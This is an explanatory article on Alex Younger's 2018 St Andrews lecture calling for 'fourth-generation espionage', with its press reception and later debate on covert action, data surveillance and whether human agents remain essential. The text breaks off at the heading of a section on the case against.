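# Alex Younger's 2018 St Andrews speech on "fourth-generation espionage"

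## What Younger said at St Andrews, and why he said it

Sir Alex Younger (1963–2026) was chief of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), Britain's foreign intelligence agency, from November 2014 to September 2020. On 3 December 2018 he gave a public lecture at the University of St Andrews, his old university, and said that the era called for "a fourth generation espionage". He meant spying that combines the old skill of winning people's trust with faster innovation, new partnerships and a younger, more diverse workforce. He argued that digital technology endangered secret services' traditional methods, but that human sources would matter even more in the complicated world it was helping to create.

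Younger took his degree in economics and computer science, according to the University of St Andrews' *Remembering St Andrews alumnus and former MI6 Chief, Sir Alex Younger KCMG* (2026), and served as an infantry officer before joining MI6 in 1991. MI6 (2026) counts him as its sixteenth chief. The chief is known as C, after the first, Mansfield Cumming, who initialled the papers he had read, according to English Heritage's *First chief of the secret intelligence service (MI6) Honoured with Blue Plaque* (2015). When Younger died on 2 June 2026, the defence think tank RUSI, in *Sir Alex Younger KCMG* (2026), recalled him as the longest-serving chief in half a century.

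MI6 deals in human intelligence, which is information that comes through relationships with people rather than from intercepted messages, imagery or published sources. Its officers are employees who often travel under cover, using a false identity or occupation to hide their real work. An agent is an outsider with access to secrets, for instance in a foreign government or a terrorist group, who agrees to help MI6 and may risk a livelihood or a life by doing so.

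Younger's first assignment, which he described publicly for the first time at St Andrews, involved all of these. In the mid-1990s his superiors told him to penetrate an organisation in the Western Balkans that was "intent on genocide", and he started from scratch. He travelled under a false name and spent many nights drinking homemade alcohol with people who might know what the parties to the war intended. Through those nights he formed the secret relationships he had gone there to make.

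Younger seldom spoke in public. Reuters' *British spy chief says Islamic State plotting attacks* described a speech of 8 December 2016 as his first major one since he took the job, which makes St Andrews the second in four years. In *MI6 'C' speech on fourth generation espionage*, which the government published the day he gave it, Younger offered two reasons for speaking publicly: he wanted people to know what MI6 really did, as opposed to the myths, and he wanted talented young people to apply. The timing suggests he was also responding to an attack nine months earlier. In March 2018, Russian operatives had used a military-grade nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had come to Britain in a prisoner exchange. Younger spent a good part of the lecture warning Moscow not to underestimate Britain and thanking the allies that had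 expelled Russian intelligence officers in response.

### The argument in order

Younger's argument started from the world's growing complexity. He said that countries, people and machines had become so interconnected, and technology was changing so fast, that four boundaries Britain had relied on for its security were wearing away: those between the virtual and the real, the domestic and the international, states and non-state actors, and war and peace. He acknowledged that Britain's opponents had not created this ambiguity, but said they were keen to exploit it and probed British institutions and defences in ways that stopped short of ordinary warfare. He called the results hybrid threats. These combined cyber attacks, misinformation and disguised military force, as in Ukraine, with official denials that nobody was really expected to believe.

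This doesn't explain why blurred boundaries would trouble one side more than the other. Younger explained it six years later, in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He told MPs that liberal democracies build their laws around these boundaries. These laws let governments do things in wartime that they forbid in peacetime, and they give an agency like his different powers at home and abroad. An autocracy with no such rules can do something that "has the effect of war" while staying under the threshold at which a democracy would respond, and it knows that the law will constrain the response. So boundaries meant to check the state's own power become weak points when an opponent ignores them.

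At St Andrews, Younger said that MI6 existed to dispel ambiguity and that its officers were "at home" in it. But he said they would have to keep adapting, and he set out three ways in which they were doing so.

The first was partnership. A country under pressure on several fronts struggles to see everything an opponent is attempting, so its agencies need to pool what each of them sees. The government called this the Fusion Doctrine. It came from the Cabinet Office's *National Security Capability Review*, published on 28 March 2018, a few weeks after Salisbury. Under the doctrine, the National Security Council, the committee of ministers that oversees security policy, starts from an objective and considers every tool that might serve it, whether military, economic, diplomatic or cultural. For each priority, one senior official is responsible for the options and for carrying out the chosen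 strategy. The Cabinet Office presented the arrangement partly as a lesson from the official inquiry into the Iraq war. Its chart of available tools lists the single word "covert" alongside development aid, regulation, border controls and soft power.

Fusion was the project of Mark Sedwill, then national security adviser, as RUSI noted on its first anniversary. Sedwill had been at St Andrews with Younger, according to Civil Service World's *Tributes paid to former MI6 chief Sir Alex Younger*, and parts of Younger's lecture read like Sedwill's doctrine applied to MI6. Younger described partnership as concentric circles. Inside MI6, teams of agent-runners, analysts, linguists, data scientists and engineers had replaced the lone officer with his blank sheet of paper. Around them stood MI5, the domestic security service, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications; then the police, the Foreign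 Office and the armed forces; then the allies, beginning with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He thought this breadth of partnership explained the hybrid threat, since opponents without such partners would look for cheaper ways to offset the disadvantage.

The second change, Younger said, was that MI6's task was now "to master covert action in the data age". Covert action is secret activity that aims to change events or someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary intelligence work aims only to find things out. Younger said that finding out secrets had been the main task when he joined. Against hybrid threats that was "not enough", and MI6 also had to be able to change what an adversary did.

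Younger's examples were less dramatic than the phrase. He said that MI6 and its sister agencies had disrupted several serious Islamic State plots since his last speech, and that some agents had died in the work. He also described a policy of imposing consequences for hostile states' bad behaviour until the Russian government concluded that it was not worth the risk. Most of the consequences he listed were public. Britain had named the Salisbury attackers, organised the largest collective expulsion of Russian intelligence officers ever, and blamed Russia for NotPetya, a destructive cyber attack on Ukraine that spread to other countries. The UK government later cited the Salisbury response as an example of Fusion, a term that describes it better than "covert action" does. Younger did not explain what role data had played. Historians and practitioners soon argued over how much he had actually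 announced.

The third change was to keep technology working in MI6's favour. Younger said that bulk data and modern analytics "make the modern world transparent". Bulk data means large datasets, mostly about people of no intelligence interest, that analysts search by computer for the few who matter. This transparency had helped to embarrass the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, after Salisbury, and it could embarrass MI6 in the same way. BBC News, in *Alex Younger*, drew out the implication that cover no longer stood up to scrutiny as it once had. Younger reported that cyber was MI6's fastest-growing directorate and mentioned a new investment fund for work with technology companies. But he called the deepest consequence of the technology "a human one". MI6 needed different people, and he closed the lecture with a recruitment appeal.

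### What the "fourth" counts

Younger reached the number four by two separate routes, a few sentences apart.

One reading of "fourth-generation" was industrial. Younger said the world was in the early stages of a "fourth industrial revolution", which called for fourth-generation espionage. In this scheme, the first revolution brought steam power, the second electricity and mass production, and the third electronics and computing. The fourth blurs the lines between the physical, the digital and the biological. The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, had done much to popularise the idea. Its own writer took up this reading at once in *MI6 chief calls for espionage 4.0* (Fleming, 2018), whose title restates Younger's term in the style of a software version number.

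Younger also traced MI6's history, saying it had evolved to meet each "generation of threat", from the world wars to the Cold War to transnational dangers such as international terrorism, and was now evolving again for the hybrid age. The hybrid age is the fourth generation if the two world wars count as one.

Younger's generations of espionage have little in common with the industrial revolutions beyond the number four. MI6 traces its origins to 1909, well into the age of electricity, so there was never a first-generation MI6 to match the first industrial revolution, the age of steam. His account of the generations has problems of its own. He lists terrorism as a third-generation threat, but a few paragraphs later he calls it "the ultimate manifestation" of the eroded boundaries that define the fourth, and the main reason for taking up covert action. He then describes hostile states as "a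 wholly separate problem". In 2025 he told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the hybrid threat was "not new", since propaganda, subversion and sabotage had always been part of conflict between states. In his view, a connected society now offers attackers more openings.

So the label does not work well as the name of a threat. It works better as the name of a period, because the spread of connected devices and searchable data is a real change that can be roughly dated, though "the data age", which Younger also used, is a plainer name for it. The label makes most sense as the name of a method, which is how Younger used it in his one formal definition. The method combines the traditional human skills of espionage with faster innovation, new partnerships and "a mindset that mobilises diversity and empowers the young".

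Even Younger's account of the method shifts a little. Near the end, he summed it up as deeper partnerships, covert action, penalties for hostile acts, and innovation. Only partnership and innovation also appear in his first definition, which included human skills, diversity and youth. The first definition describes an organisation, while the second describes what it does to its opponents. This looseness is a minor fault in a lecture to students, but anyone who cites "fourth-generation espionage" as a doctrine should know that Younger defined it in two different ways in the same speech.

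### How little of it concerned AI

Younger was worried about searchable records, and the picture of an officer's life that an opponent could assemble from them. He said little about artificial intelligence, though later readers may expect a speech about technology and spying to focus on it. The published text uses the term twice, once in a compliment to St Andrews as a place to study the subject and once, mainly as a contrast, in the line that even in an era of artificial intelligence "you need human intelligence". "Machine learning" occurs once, in a list with bulk data and modern analytics.

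Blaise Metreweli, who became the second MI6 chief after Younger in 2025, has emphasised AI risks that his 2018 lecture did not mention. She told a conference in Doha on 5 December 2026 that MI6 was tracking "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* (2026). Geo News' *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026) reported that these included the chance that AI would speed up access to chemical, biological or autonomous weapons.

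### Where the ideas came from

Most of Younger's remarks on technology repeated points he had made before. He first spoke publicly as chief on 30 March 2015, when he unveiled a plaque to Cumming at the Whitehall Court building that had been Cumming's home and headquarters. The Taipei Times quoted him as saying that data offered a "priceless opportunity" to work more precisely and protect agents better, but that the same technology let opponents see what MI6 was doing. "So we find ourselves in a technology arms race," he concluded. BIIA's *Intelligence agencies in technological race with terrorists and criminals* reports that he also described traditional espionage as increasingly intertwined with "technical operations".

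In September 2016 Younger predicted that within five years there would be "two sorts of intelligence services": those that had understood the information revolution and prospered, and those that had done neither. He was in Washington for a public forum that the CIA held with George Washington University, on a panel with the Afghan and Australian intelligence chiefs (Mitchell, 2016, *Security Chiefs Discuss National Security and Public Trust at CIA Forum*). BBC News' *MI6 set to recruit 1,000 extra staff* explained the reasons for the remark. Almost everyone in Western societies now leaves traces online, which makes it hard to pass off an invented person as real, and a search engine given a photograph of an officer under an assumed name can find older pictures under the real one. The Asian Age reported that on the same visit he called the internet and technological advances an "existential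 threat and a golden opportunity".

Younger again used both phrases, along with the term hybrid warfare, in his December 2016 speech at MI6 headquarters, which WIRED UK covered in *MI6 boss brands the IP Act a vital weapon*. He included cyber attacks, propaganda and the subversion of democracy in hybrid warfare. RNZ's *Terrorism threat to UK 'unprecedented'* (2016) quoted him calling the risks "a fundamental threat to our sovereignty".

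Younger had softened some of this by the time he spoke at St Andrews. The "existential threat" had become a "potentially existential challenge" to the traditional operating methods of a secret agency, which is narrower than a challenge to its existence. He still described two sorts of intelligence service, but without the five-year deadline, and he had already placed the British agencies among those that understood. He offered no evidence for that placement beyond the changes he was describing.

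Three things were new in Younger's 2018 speech. The first was the label "fourth-generation espionage". The second was the Fusion Doctrine, which did not exist when he last spoke, and the language of costs that came with it. In March the Cabinet Office had written of raising "the cost of their malign behaviour". The third and most important was the prominence of covert action. In 2016 he had divided MI6's work into counter-terrorism, cyber and "strategic advantage", the last of which meant giving ministers the information to make the right decision at the right time. Disrupting terrorist plots was already part of the job, but in 2018 he openly placed changing an adversary's behaviour alongside discovering its secrets, and applied it to states as well as terrorists.

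### The limits he set

Because Younger had announced MI6's interest in covert action, he had to say who controls it. He said that ministers task and authorise what MI6 does, that its actions serve only government policy, and that it answers to the Investigatory Powers Commissioners, who provide independent scrutiny, and to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. He praised bulk data only when "lawfully used". He also said that MI6 would have failed if it undermined the country's values while defending them. He had made the same point in nearly the same words in 2015 and 2016, so it evidently mattered to him beyond this one speech.

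The record behind these assurances was mixed. WIRED UK's *MI6 boss brands the IP Act a vital weapon* noted that MI5, MI6 and GCHQ had collected bulk data unlawfully for about a decade before Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act in 2016. The Act gave the practice a legal basis and required both a minister and a judicial authority to approve the most intrusive measures. In 2015 the Taipei Times noted complaints that the oversight committee was ineffectual in reining in the agencies.

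Younger did volunteer one failure. He said that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, MI6 sent out some officers who were not fully prepared for what they would face, and was slow to put this right. He was responding to a recent Intelligence and Security Committee report on the mistreatment and rendition of detainees, which he said had made hard reading. The words "mistreatment" and "rendition" do not appear in his text. He told the students that MI6 had since improved its policy, training and guidance, and now worked under stronger oversight.

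## How reporters, practitioners and historians read the speech

AOL's *Don’t underestimate our determination and capabilities, MI6 head warns Russia* (2018) reported Younger's warning the day before he gave the lecture. It quoted him on "perpetual confrontation", "blurred lines" and a "fourth generation of espionage", and reported that he would single out Russia. The big news agencies kept the focus on the warning to Russia.

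### The warning to Moscow

The Reuters report *Britain's MI6 spymaster cautions Russia* (Faulconbridge, 2018) opened with Younger telling the Kremlin not to underestimate the West. For AFP, Zaks made the warning more personal in *Britain's spy chief breaks silence to warn Putin*, writing that London would no longer take the Kremlin at its word.

Reporters had good reason to lead on Russia. The Salisbury attack was only nine months old, and, as Zaks pointed out, the head of MI6 rarely confronts Kremlin leaders directly. Younger also needed the news agencies to carry his warning beyond a lecture hall in Fife to the people it was meant for.

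Still, the coverage was sharper than the lecture. Younger did not name Vladimir Putin in the lecture. He referred to "the president of Russia" in a later answer about Skripal's pardon, but that president was Dmitry Medvedev, as Zaks explained. Younger also told the students that Britain did not seek to destabilise Russia, and that it would "respond positively" if Russian behaviour changed. Faulconbridge quoted only the first of these statements, and Zaks quoted neither.

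Zaks complained that Younger had referred only "obliquely" to fourth-generation espionage and had not spelled out what MI6 was changing after the Skripal attack. The first complaint is unfair, because Younger defined the term and spent much of the lecture on the three changes it involved. Zaks may have been working partly from the advance extracts, since he paired the term with "blurred lines", as AOL had in its preview. He was right about MI6's response to the attack, though, because Younger mentioned a growing cyber directorate and a new investment fund but linked neither to it.

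Both agencies reported Moscow's standing denial that it had attacked Skripal. Faulconbridge also reported Moscow's accusation that British intelligence had staged the attack to stir up hysteria against Russia. Neither agency quoted a Russian reply to the speech itself.

### China and the question session

Two British newspapers led their reports with China, which Younger did not mention in the lecture. Their material came from the session afterwards, when he took questions and, according to the University of St Andrews, talked with its principal, Sally Mapstone. The government's published text covers only the lecture, so it can't be used to check his answers.

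The Financial Times report, which The Irish Times ran as *Head of MI6 warns of Huawei security concerns*, focused on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The United States, Australia and New Zealand had barred Huawei from their future 5G mobile networks. Britain had not yet chosen, and Younger said it had "some decisions" to take about how comfortable it was with Chinese ownership of such technology. A special laboratory already tested the Huawei equipment in British networks, but he thought 5G would make Huawei's equipment harder to monitor. He added that China had "a different legal and ethical framework" and could exploit datasets "on a scale that we can only dream of".

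The headline of Sengupta's (2018) article in the Independent, *‘Power, money and politics is going east’*, came from another of Younger's answers. Sengupta opened by reporting that Younger had warned that China's technological dominance was a greater future risk than Russia. He also reported that Younger had taken a particular interest in President Xi Jinping's ambition to dominate smart communications, artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and genetics. Younger does not compare the two risks in any of the remarks Sengupta quoted, so the ranking may be Sengupta's own summary.

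The best reason for leading on China is that Younger sounded much less sure in these answers than in the lecture that technology would favour his own side. He had just told liberal democracies to approach technology with confidence, "as the originators of this technology", but he now described China as a rival that might own the next generation of it and that faced fewer limits on what it did with data.

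The wording of Younger's answers to reporters is less certain than the wording of the lecture. Asked about the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, he called it "an appalling attack, shocking" according to the Irish Times, while Sengupta quotes him as saying "horrible" and "absolutely barbaric". Reporters also asked about Matthew Hedges, a British academic whom the United Arab Emirates had jailed as an MI6 spy and then pardoned. Both reports quote Younger as "perplexed" by the case but differ on his next sentence. He may have answered the same questions more than once. The meaning is the same in both reports, but the quotations are closer to reporters' notes than to a transcript. Sengupta's account of the lecture also differs from the published text in one passage, where he has Younger dating Britain's public attribution of the NotPetya cyber attack to March 2018 and the text gives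 February.

Younger did not confirm that Skripal had ever been an MI6 agent, though Faulconbridge and Sengupta both reported it as fact.

### Human skill and machines

Government and technology outlets were more interested in fourth-generation espionage itself. In *MI6 chief calls for tech-enabled ‘fourth-generation espionage’*, Trendall (2018) told Civil Service World readers that Younger wanted a new era of spying that "melds human and artificial intelligence". This reading is the closest to Younger's own definition, which begins with "fusing our traditional human skills with accelerated innovation". But innovation covers more than artificial intelligence, which Younger mentioned mainly to say that human intelligence would still be needed. The Sociable put that contrast in its headline, *‘In an era of AI, you need human intelligence’*. It also called the lecture his first public speech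 in four years, when it was his second.

The World Economic Forum had its own reason to like the speech, since its founder, Klaus Schwab, had coined the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution". Fleming, a Forum staff writer, used Younger's remarks to introduce the Forum's concerns about insecure smart devices on company networks, a subject Younger had not discussed. The article carries a disclaimer that the views are Fleming's alone.

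Fleming also presented separate parts of the lecture as continuous quotations, and in one case this changes the argument. He quotes Younger as saying that democracies should be confident about technology and, in the next sentence, that MI6's task is "to master covert action in the data age". In the lecture, those two statements are several minutes apart. Younger turned to covert action after discussing hybrid threats and terrorism, and he placed it "alongside our core mission" of finding out what adversaries intend. Fleming's version omits that qualification and makes covert action look like a branch of technology policy.

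The worst misreading concerned the word "existential". *In rare speech, MI6 chief says cyber brings potentially existential challenge* (2018), from the American defence technology outlet C4ISRNET, reported that the challenge was to liberal democracies. Younger had said it was to a secret agency's traditional operating methods. The slip is easy to understand, because he mentions liberal democracies two sentences later, but there he tells them to be confident. Trendall printed the whole passage correctly.

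C4ISRNET also described MI6 as changing from a human intelligence agency into one that embraced technological innovation. But Younger had said he did not expect that the human intelligence role "will ever change fundamentally".

### A former CIA officer's programme

Val LeTellier, who used to recruit and run agents for the CIA, did more with Younger's phrase than any of the reporters. His article exists in two versions. The shorter one, *The Challenges of Fourth Generation Espionage*, is undated but calls Younger the "then" chief, so it dates from after September 2020. The fuller one, on ClearanceJobs, has a footnote citing Wikipedia as of June 2021, so he finished it at least two and a half years after the speech.

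The shorter version mostly describes the problem. LeTellier argues that cameras, phones, commercial data and analytics are undermining the old methods at the same time, so agencies can't deal with them one by one. In the ClearanceJobs version, he adds that American services must "evolve or die", first by making their staff understand what the technology does to their missions, and then by paying for "next generation tradecraft" to counter or exploit it. He wants officers on the street to have tools for measuring and reducing the risk from digital surveillance, and officers working online under invented identities to have tools for getting past the checks that social media platforms use to confirm that users are real.

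LeTellier's most useful idea is "technological reciprocity", his term for how an agency learns about defence by working on attack, and vice versa. An agency that learns to find people through their data also learns how others could find its own officers. One that builds discreet ways to pay agents gets better at spotting how its opponents pay theirs. Younger called the same technology both an opportunity and a danger, but he did not explain how a service might use one to manage the other.

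LeTellier's doctrine is narrower than Younger's. It keeps the technology but drops the partnerships, the covert action and the appeal for diverse and younger recruits. LeTellier also alters the quotation he starts from. Younger's sentence about data making the world "transparent" went on to cite a British success, the GRU's embarrassment after Salisbury. LeTellier omits that example and ends the sentence at "transparent". He then adds, as if it came next, a reworded line from earlier in the lecture about keeping technology on our side.

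LeTellier also had a commercial interest. According to his biography, he had recently co-founded 4th Gen Solutions to develop "next generation tradecraft capabilities" for intelligence officers, which is close to what he urges governments to buy in the article. That doesn't make his diagnosis wrong, but his article is weak evidence that the profession had taken up Younger's idea.

Kyle Cunliffe, a historian at the University of Salford who studies spying in Russia and China, also quotes Younger, but from the CIA's Washington conference of September 2016 rather than this speech. *Hard target espionage in the information era* (Cunliffe, 2021) quotes him on the "existential threat" that officers face, and *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage* (Cunliffe, 2023) adds his phrase "golden opportunity".

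### Collecting secrets or acting on them

The most serious disagreement is over covert action, and it surfaced seven years later because of a speech by a different chief. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of MI6, 15 December 2025*, Metreweli (2025) promised more audacity, "tapping into – if you like – our historical SOE instincts". The Special Operations Executive (SOE) was Britain's sabotage and subversion organisation in the Second World War. Some commentators took her to mean that MI6 would now confront the Russian services directly.

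Gordon Corera, formerly the BBC's security correspondent, wrote in Engelsberg Ideas' *The evolving world of MI6* that Younger's line about SOE hinted that MI6 was preparing to take the fight to the Russians more aggressively, "even if not quite playing by their rules". He described a long-standing tension inside MI6 between collecting intelligence and covert action. He gave the case for action as being that intelligence is no good if it sits half-read in a folder on a minister's desk.

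Corera called this emphasis on acting as well as gathering intelligence MI6's "new focus", but Younger had announced almost exactly that in 2018, when he said that knowing what an adversary was doing was "not enough". The emphasis was not new in 2018 either, and the main novelty may have been that a serving chief stated it publicly. Cormac had written in *Disruption and Deniable Interventionism*, before the speech, that Britain "has long engaged in covert action" and still did, although secrecy kept the subject out of debates about foreign policy.

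The historian Dan Lomas disagreed in RUSI's *Is the UK About to See SOE Reborn?* (2026), answering the title's question with a no. MI6 took over special operations after the war, and in the 1950s a group of officers nicknamed the "Robber Barons" pushed for aggressive action in the Middle East and elsewhere. Even then, Lomas says, such operations were only a fraction of MI6's work. In his view, MI6's influence comes from the secret reports it shares across government, which let others act. When Britain wants to disrupt an opponent directly, MI6 can contribute through the National Cyber Force, where it works with GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence.

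Lomas also thinks SOE is an odd model for MI6 to choose, because the two organisations were rivals. SOE's job was to cause chaos in enemy territory, where MI6 was trying to build networks of agents. Sabotage brings police and soldiers into places where agents are trying to go unnoticed, and MI6 often complained that SOE was putting its sources at risk. A service that does both jobs has to manage that conflict internally.

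Younger's examples fit Lomas's account rather well. He said that MI6 disrupted terrorist threats abroad "through our partnerships", and that the allies who expelled Russian officers after Salisbury had trusted British intelligence. In the Salisbury case, at least, MI6 helped to supply the information and other governments openly acted on it. But Younger never said that covert action would take up most of MI6's time, so the fact that special operations were once a small share of its work does not count against him. A few operations could still matter a great deal. Cormac, Goodman and Holman, in *A modern-day requirement for co-ordinated covert action*, call covert action potentially "an important weapon", though a risky one that British officials spent decades learning to coordinate.

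Outsiders can't tell whether MI6 has run more operations of its own against hostile states since 2018 because, as Lomas notes, it does not release its records. Few writers have criticised the speech at length. Lomas gives Younger only a few sentences because he is mainly criticising the excitement over Metreweli's remark. He also misquotes Younger as saying "digital age" instead of "data age".

### The obituaries

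When Younger died in June 2026, obituaries gave the speech uneven attention. The Associated Press obituary, which ABC News ran as *Former MI6 spy chief Alex Younger has died aged 62* (2026), drew on the speech only for his time in the Balkans and the homemade alcohol. It gave more space to his 2016 jokes about James Bond and did not mention fourth-generation espionage. The New York Times opened its obituary by saying that he had promoted the use of technology while confronting Islamic State and Russia.

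The phrase reappeared in warmer tributes. The University of St Andrews recalled his lecture as "highlighting the importance" of fourth-generation espionage and of fusing human and technical capabilities. The African Mirror's *A brother in intelligence arms* said he had championed the idea, and credited him with seeing before many of his peers that future wars would be fought through "algorithms and disinformation". Younger warned of misinformation in 2018 but did not mention algorithms. Both tributes describe fourth-generation espionage as combining people and technology, and omit the partnerships, diversity and young recruits that his definition also included.

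## Whether human agents remain essential when data exposes spies

Near the start of the lecture, before he discussed data, Younger said he did not expect that MI6's human intelligence role "will ever change fundamentally", because Britain would always need to understand the "motivations, intentions and aspirations" of people in other countries. He added that human intelligence "will become even more important in a more complex world".

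Whether human agents remain essential involves three separate questions: whether they supply anything that machines cannot, whether MI6 can still recruit and run them without getting them caught, and whether what they supply is becoming more valuable compared with intercepts, imagery and everything else a government can now collect. Younger was confident that agents supply something unique, because they can explain intentions. A satellite can photograph a column of tanks, but it takes someone who attends the right meetings to explain what the general means to do with them. He was far less confident about agents' safety, because he saw data as a "potentially existential challenge" to the methods that keep them alive. His only argument that agents are becoming relatively more valuable was the world's complexity. That argument is weak, because a more complex world could make every kind of intelligence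 equally more useful.

If data makes agents harder to run, there will be fewer of them, and each may be more valuable simply because agents are scarce. Younger could then be right that each agent is becoming more valuable, even while MI6 learned less from its agents overall every year.

### How records unmasked the Salisbury suspects

Younger mentioned the exposure of the Salisbury attackers in a single sentence, as an example of how data had made the world more transparent. They had been exposed only weeks earlier. In September 2018 British prosecutors charged two Russians who had travelled as Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov. Detectives had compared thousands of hours of camera footage with travel records, and could show that the pair landed at Gatwick from Moscow on 2 March, visited Salisbury the next day, returned there on the 4th, walked near Skripal's house, and flew home from Heathrow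 that night. Their passports were genuine Russian documents, but the police thought the names were false.

The two men told Russian television that they were tourists who had come to see Salisbury's cathedral. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using open and leaked records, found their real names with its Russian partner, The Insider. The investigators obtained the men's Russian passport files and found no trace of either identity before 2009. The passport numbers were three apart, and Petrov's file was stamped with an instruction not to give out information. To identify Boshirov, the investigators searched for men of his age with the military training they thought he must have had. They found an Anatoliy Chepiga in leaked databases, then compared the photograph in his older passport file with the police pictures. They guessed that Petrov had kept his real first name and date of birth,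 which makes a false identity easier to remember. That led them to Alexander Mishkin, a military doctor, whom other records listed at the address of the GRU's headquarters.

Cameras and travel records showed where the men had gone, and old Russian files showed who they were. Nobody had to use a source or recruit one of their colleagues to expose them. Their cover failed because each man's earlier life was on file under another name, and his false identity had almost no history.

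A British officer abroad has the same weakness, and a hostile state has better access to data than Bellingcat did. Bellingcat relied on leaks, but the state already holds its own visa applications, border photographs, hotel registrations and phone records. Once it has matched the face of an officer posing as a consultant to another name, it can search those records for the people the officer met on earlier visits. This puts the agent in danger, and the agent, unlike the officer, usually can't escape by flying home.

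The Salisbury suspects attracted unusual attention because they had used a nerve agent in an English city. Most spying leaves no crime scene, and no police force watches thousands of hours of footage on the off chance of finding a spy. Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer (the American term for an officer who recruits and runs agents), argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that artificial intelligence is removing this protection, because software can sift masses of innocent data for the few signs of espionage without people having to watch it. He quotes the columnist David Ignatius on why an officer who shakes off a surveillance team may still be exposed. Cameras can record the officer's route to a hiding place and the agent's route a week later, and analysts can compare the two long afterwards.

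### Ubiquitous technical surveillance

American officials call this problem ubiquitous technical surveillance, a term that does not appear in Younger's text. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Releases Report on the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts* (2025) defines it as the widespread collection and analysis of data to connect "people to things, events, or locations". The harm comes from combining the data, since an opponent may learn very little from a single camera or phone record.

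The inspector general, the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, was announcing a redacted audit of how well the FBI protected its staff, investigations and operations from such methods. Townhall reported one case from the audit, in which an informant told the FBI that Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán's drug cartel had hired a hacker, who watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and tracked an FBI attaché there. The cartel used this kind of surveillance to find and kill informants. A criminal gang could now hire one specialist to do a job that once required governments to use teams of watchers and cars.

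According to HSToday's *Sinaloa Hack of FBI Phone Part of 'Existential' Tech Surveillance Threat*, the auditors wrote that the FBI knew of past and continuing compromises that had "threatened the safety of its sources". The FBI is mainly a domestic police and security agency, so its losses are no measure of MI6's. Still, this is the firmest public evidence that the danger Younger described goes beyond embarrassing officers and reaches their sources. The inspector general credited the FBI with several improvements. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Department of Justice's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* lists a department-wide inquiry as still under way.

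Younger was blunter after he left office. In a 2021 interview with The Record, *Former MI6 chief Sir Alex Younger on why "intelligence is fundamental"*, he recalled that when he joined in 1991, an officer could go anywhere and say anything, and nobody could check. Now, he said, "everything you do is essentially auditable", and a service with the data on its side wins while one without it is in trouble, which he called "Darwinian". He had an interest in stressing data because he was joining the board of Recorded Future, the intelligence company that publishes The Record. But he also repeated that the essence of the job, building trust with people across political and cultural barriers, had not changed.

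Younger applied the same reasoning to cyber attacks. He said people with political or economic aims carried them out, so defenders needed to understand those people and what they wanted. The attacks were not the work of computers acting on their own, "at least not yet", and his case for human intelligence depends heavily on that remaining true.

### The case for agents, with reasons

Richard Moore, who succeeded Younger in 2020, supplied some of the argument missing from the St Andrews lecture. In Prague, Moore (2023), in *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, head of SIS, 19 July 2023*, addressed whether AI would put services like his out of business and said the opposite was likely. He argued that accurate reports from agents and technical operations would become more valuable as disinformation spread, and that secrets beyond AI's reach would stand out as it searched everything openly available.

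Moore's best argument was that an agent, unlike an intercepted phone call, can do more than supply information. An officer can direct an agent towards a particular question, and the agent can come back with a better one that nobody in London had thought to ask. Some agents can also influence what a government or terrorist group decides.

Moore also made a large concession. He said human intelligence would increasingly mean "those things that machines cannot do", and he expected machines to improve with startling speed. They might predict human behaviour better than people can. If so, they would take on some of the work of understanding motives and intentions, for which Younger thought Britain would always need people. Moore relied instead on the bond that lets one person confide in another. That is a good reason to think that people will go on recruiting people, but it doesn't show that what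 the recruits know will be more valuable.

Moore also used the same speech to recruit, inviting Russians appalled by the war in Ukraine to work for MI6 and promising that their secrets would "always be safe with us". As a serving chief, he could hardly have told them that agents were becoming obsolete or that everything they did would be open to audit.

Mulligan makes the fullest case that human agents are becoming more valuable. He published it in March 2026 in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, with a disclaimer that the views are his own. He gives three largely independent reasons.

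The most original argument is about competition. AI makes technical collection cheaper, so more countries can do it well, and being good at it brings less of an advantage. This has already happened with satellite imagery, which was once limited to states that could reach space and which anyone can now buy. Mulligan compares this to betting on horses, where gamblers compete against each other. In the 1980s, gamblers with data and statistical models beat those who judged a horse by eye. Once every serious gambler had the models, they gave nobody an edge, and the advantage came from judgement again. He thinks the same will happen in intelligence, and that human agents will supply the small remainder that decides the contest. He includes in this leaders' intentions, information on computers with no outside connection, and the workings of any "off-switch" that people had deliberately hidden from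 an AI.

Mulligan's next reason is that AI can hide real communications among fakes. Suppose a country makes a certain number of phone calls a day that are worth intercepting, and uses AI to generate ten times as many fakes. An eavesdropper who heard every call could trust none of them. An agent might not know what was said on a given call but could know that it took place, so combining the two sources could reveal what neither could alone. Mulligan acknowledges that a dishonest agent can invent plausible reports with a language model and support them with forged documents. He expects this problem to stay manageable because there are far fewer agents to check than messages.

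Last, Mulligan argues that AI may make electronic communication untrustworthy, by faking voices and faces or helping to break encryption. Officers would then rely more on old techniques such as the dead drop, in which one person leaves a package for another to collect so that they never meet. Defense One (2026) highlighted this return to old methods in its report on the article. This argument is the weakest support for Younger's claim, though, because it concerns how people communicate rather than what they know. Mulligan notes that it holds whether or not anyone is using the techniques to collect intelligence.

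Mulligan's argument from competition supports Younger better than the word "complex" did, but it leaves the same gap. He acknowledges that the next human report could gain in value even if there were fewer agents and AI produced better intelligence than they did. But what a service gets from its agents also depends on how many it can keep alive, and he never weighs the higher value of a report against the greater difficulty of obtaining it.

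Mulligan does think surveillance has limits. People drop paper cups in every city every day, and no system can tell which cup holds a memory card for a spy. A security service can't investigate all litter, but it can investigate whatever a suspected intelligence officer drops. He therefore concludes that cover will matter more than ever, and that more officers should work without the protection of an official post. Salisbury makes that advice hard to follow, because the records destroyed the Russians' cover, and an officer with no embassy post needs a false or partly false life that will survive years of checking. LeTellier, who wanted better tools for measuring exposure, was working on that part of the problem.

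### The case against

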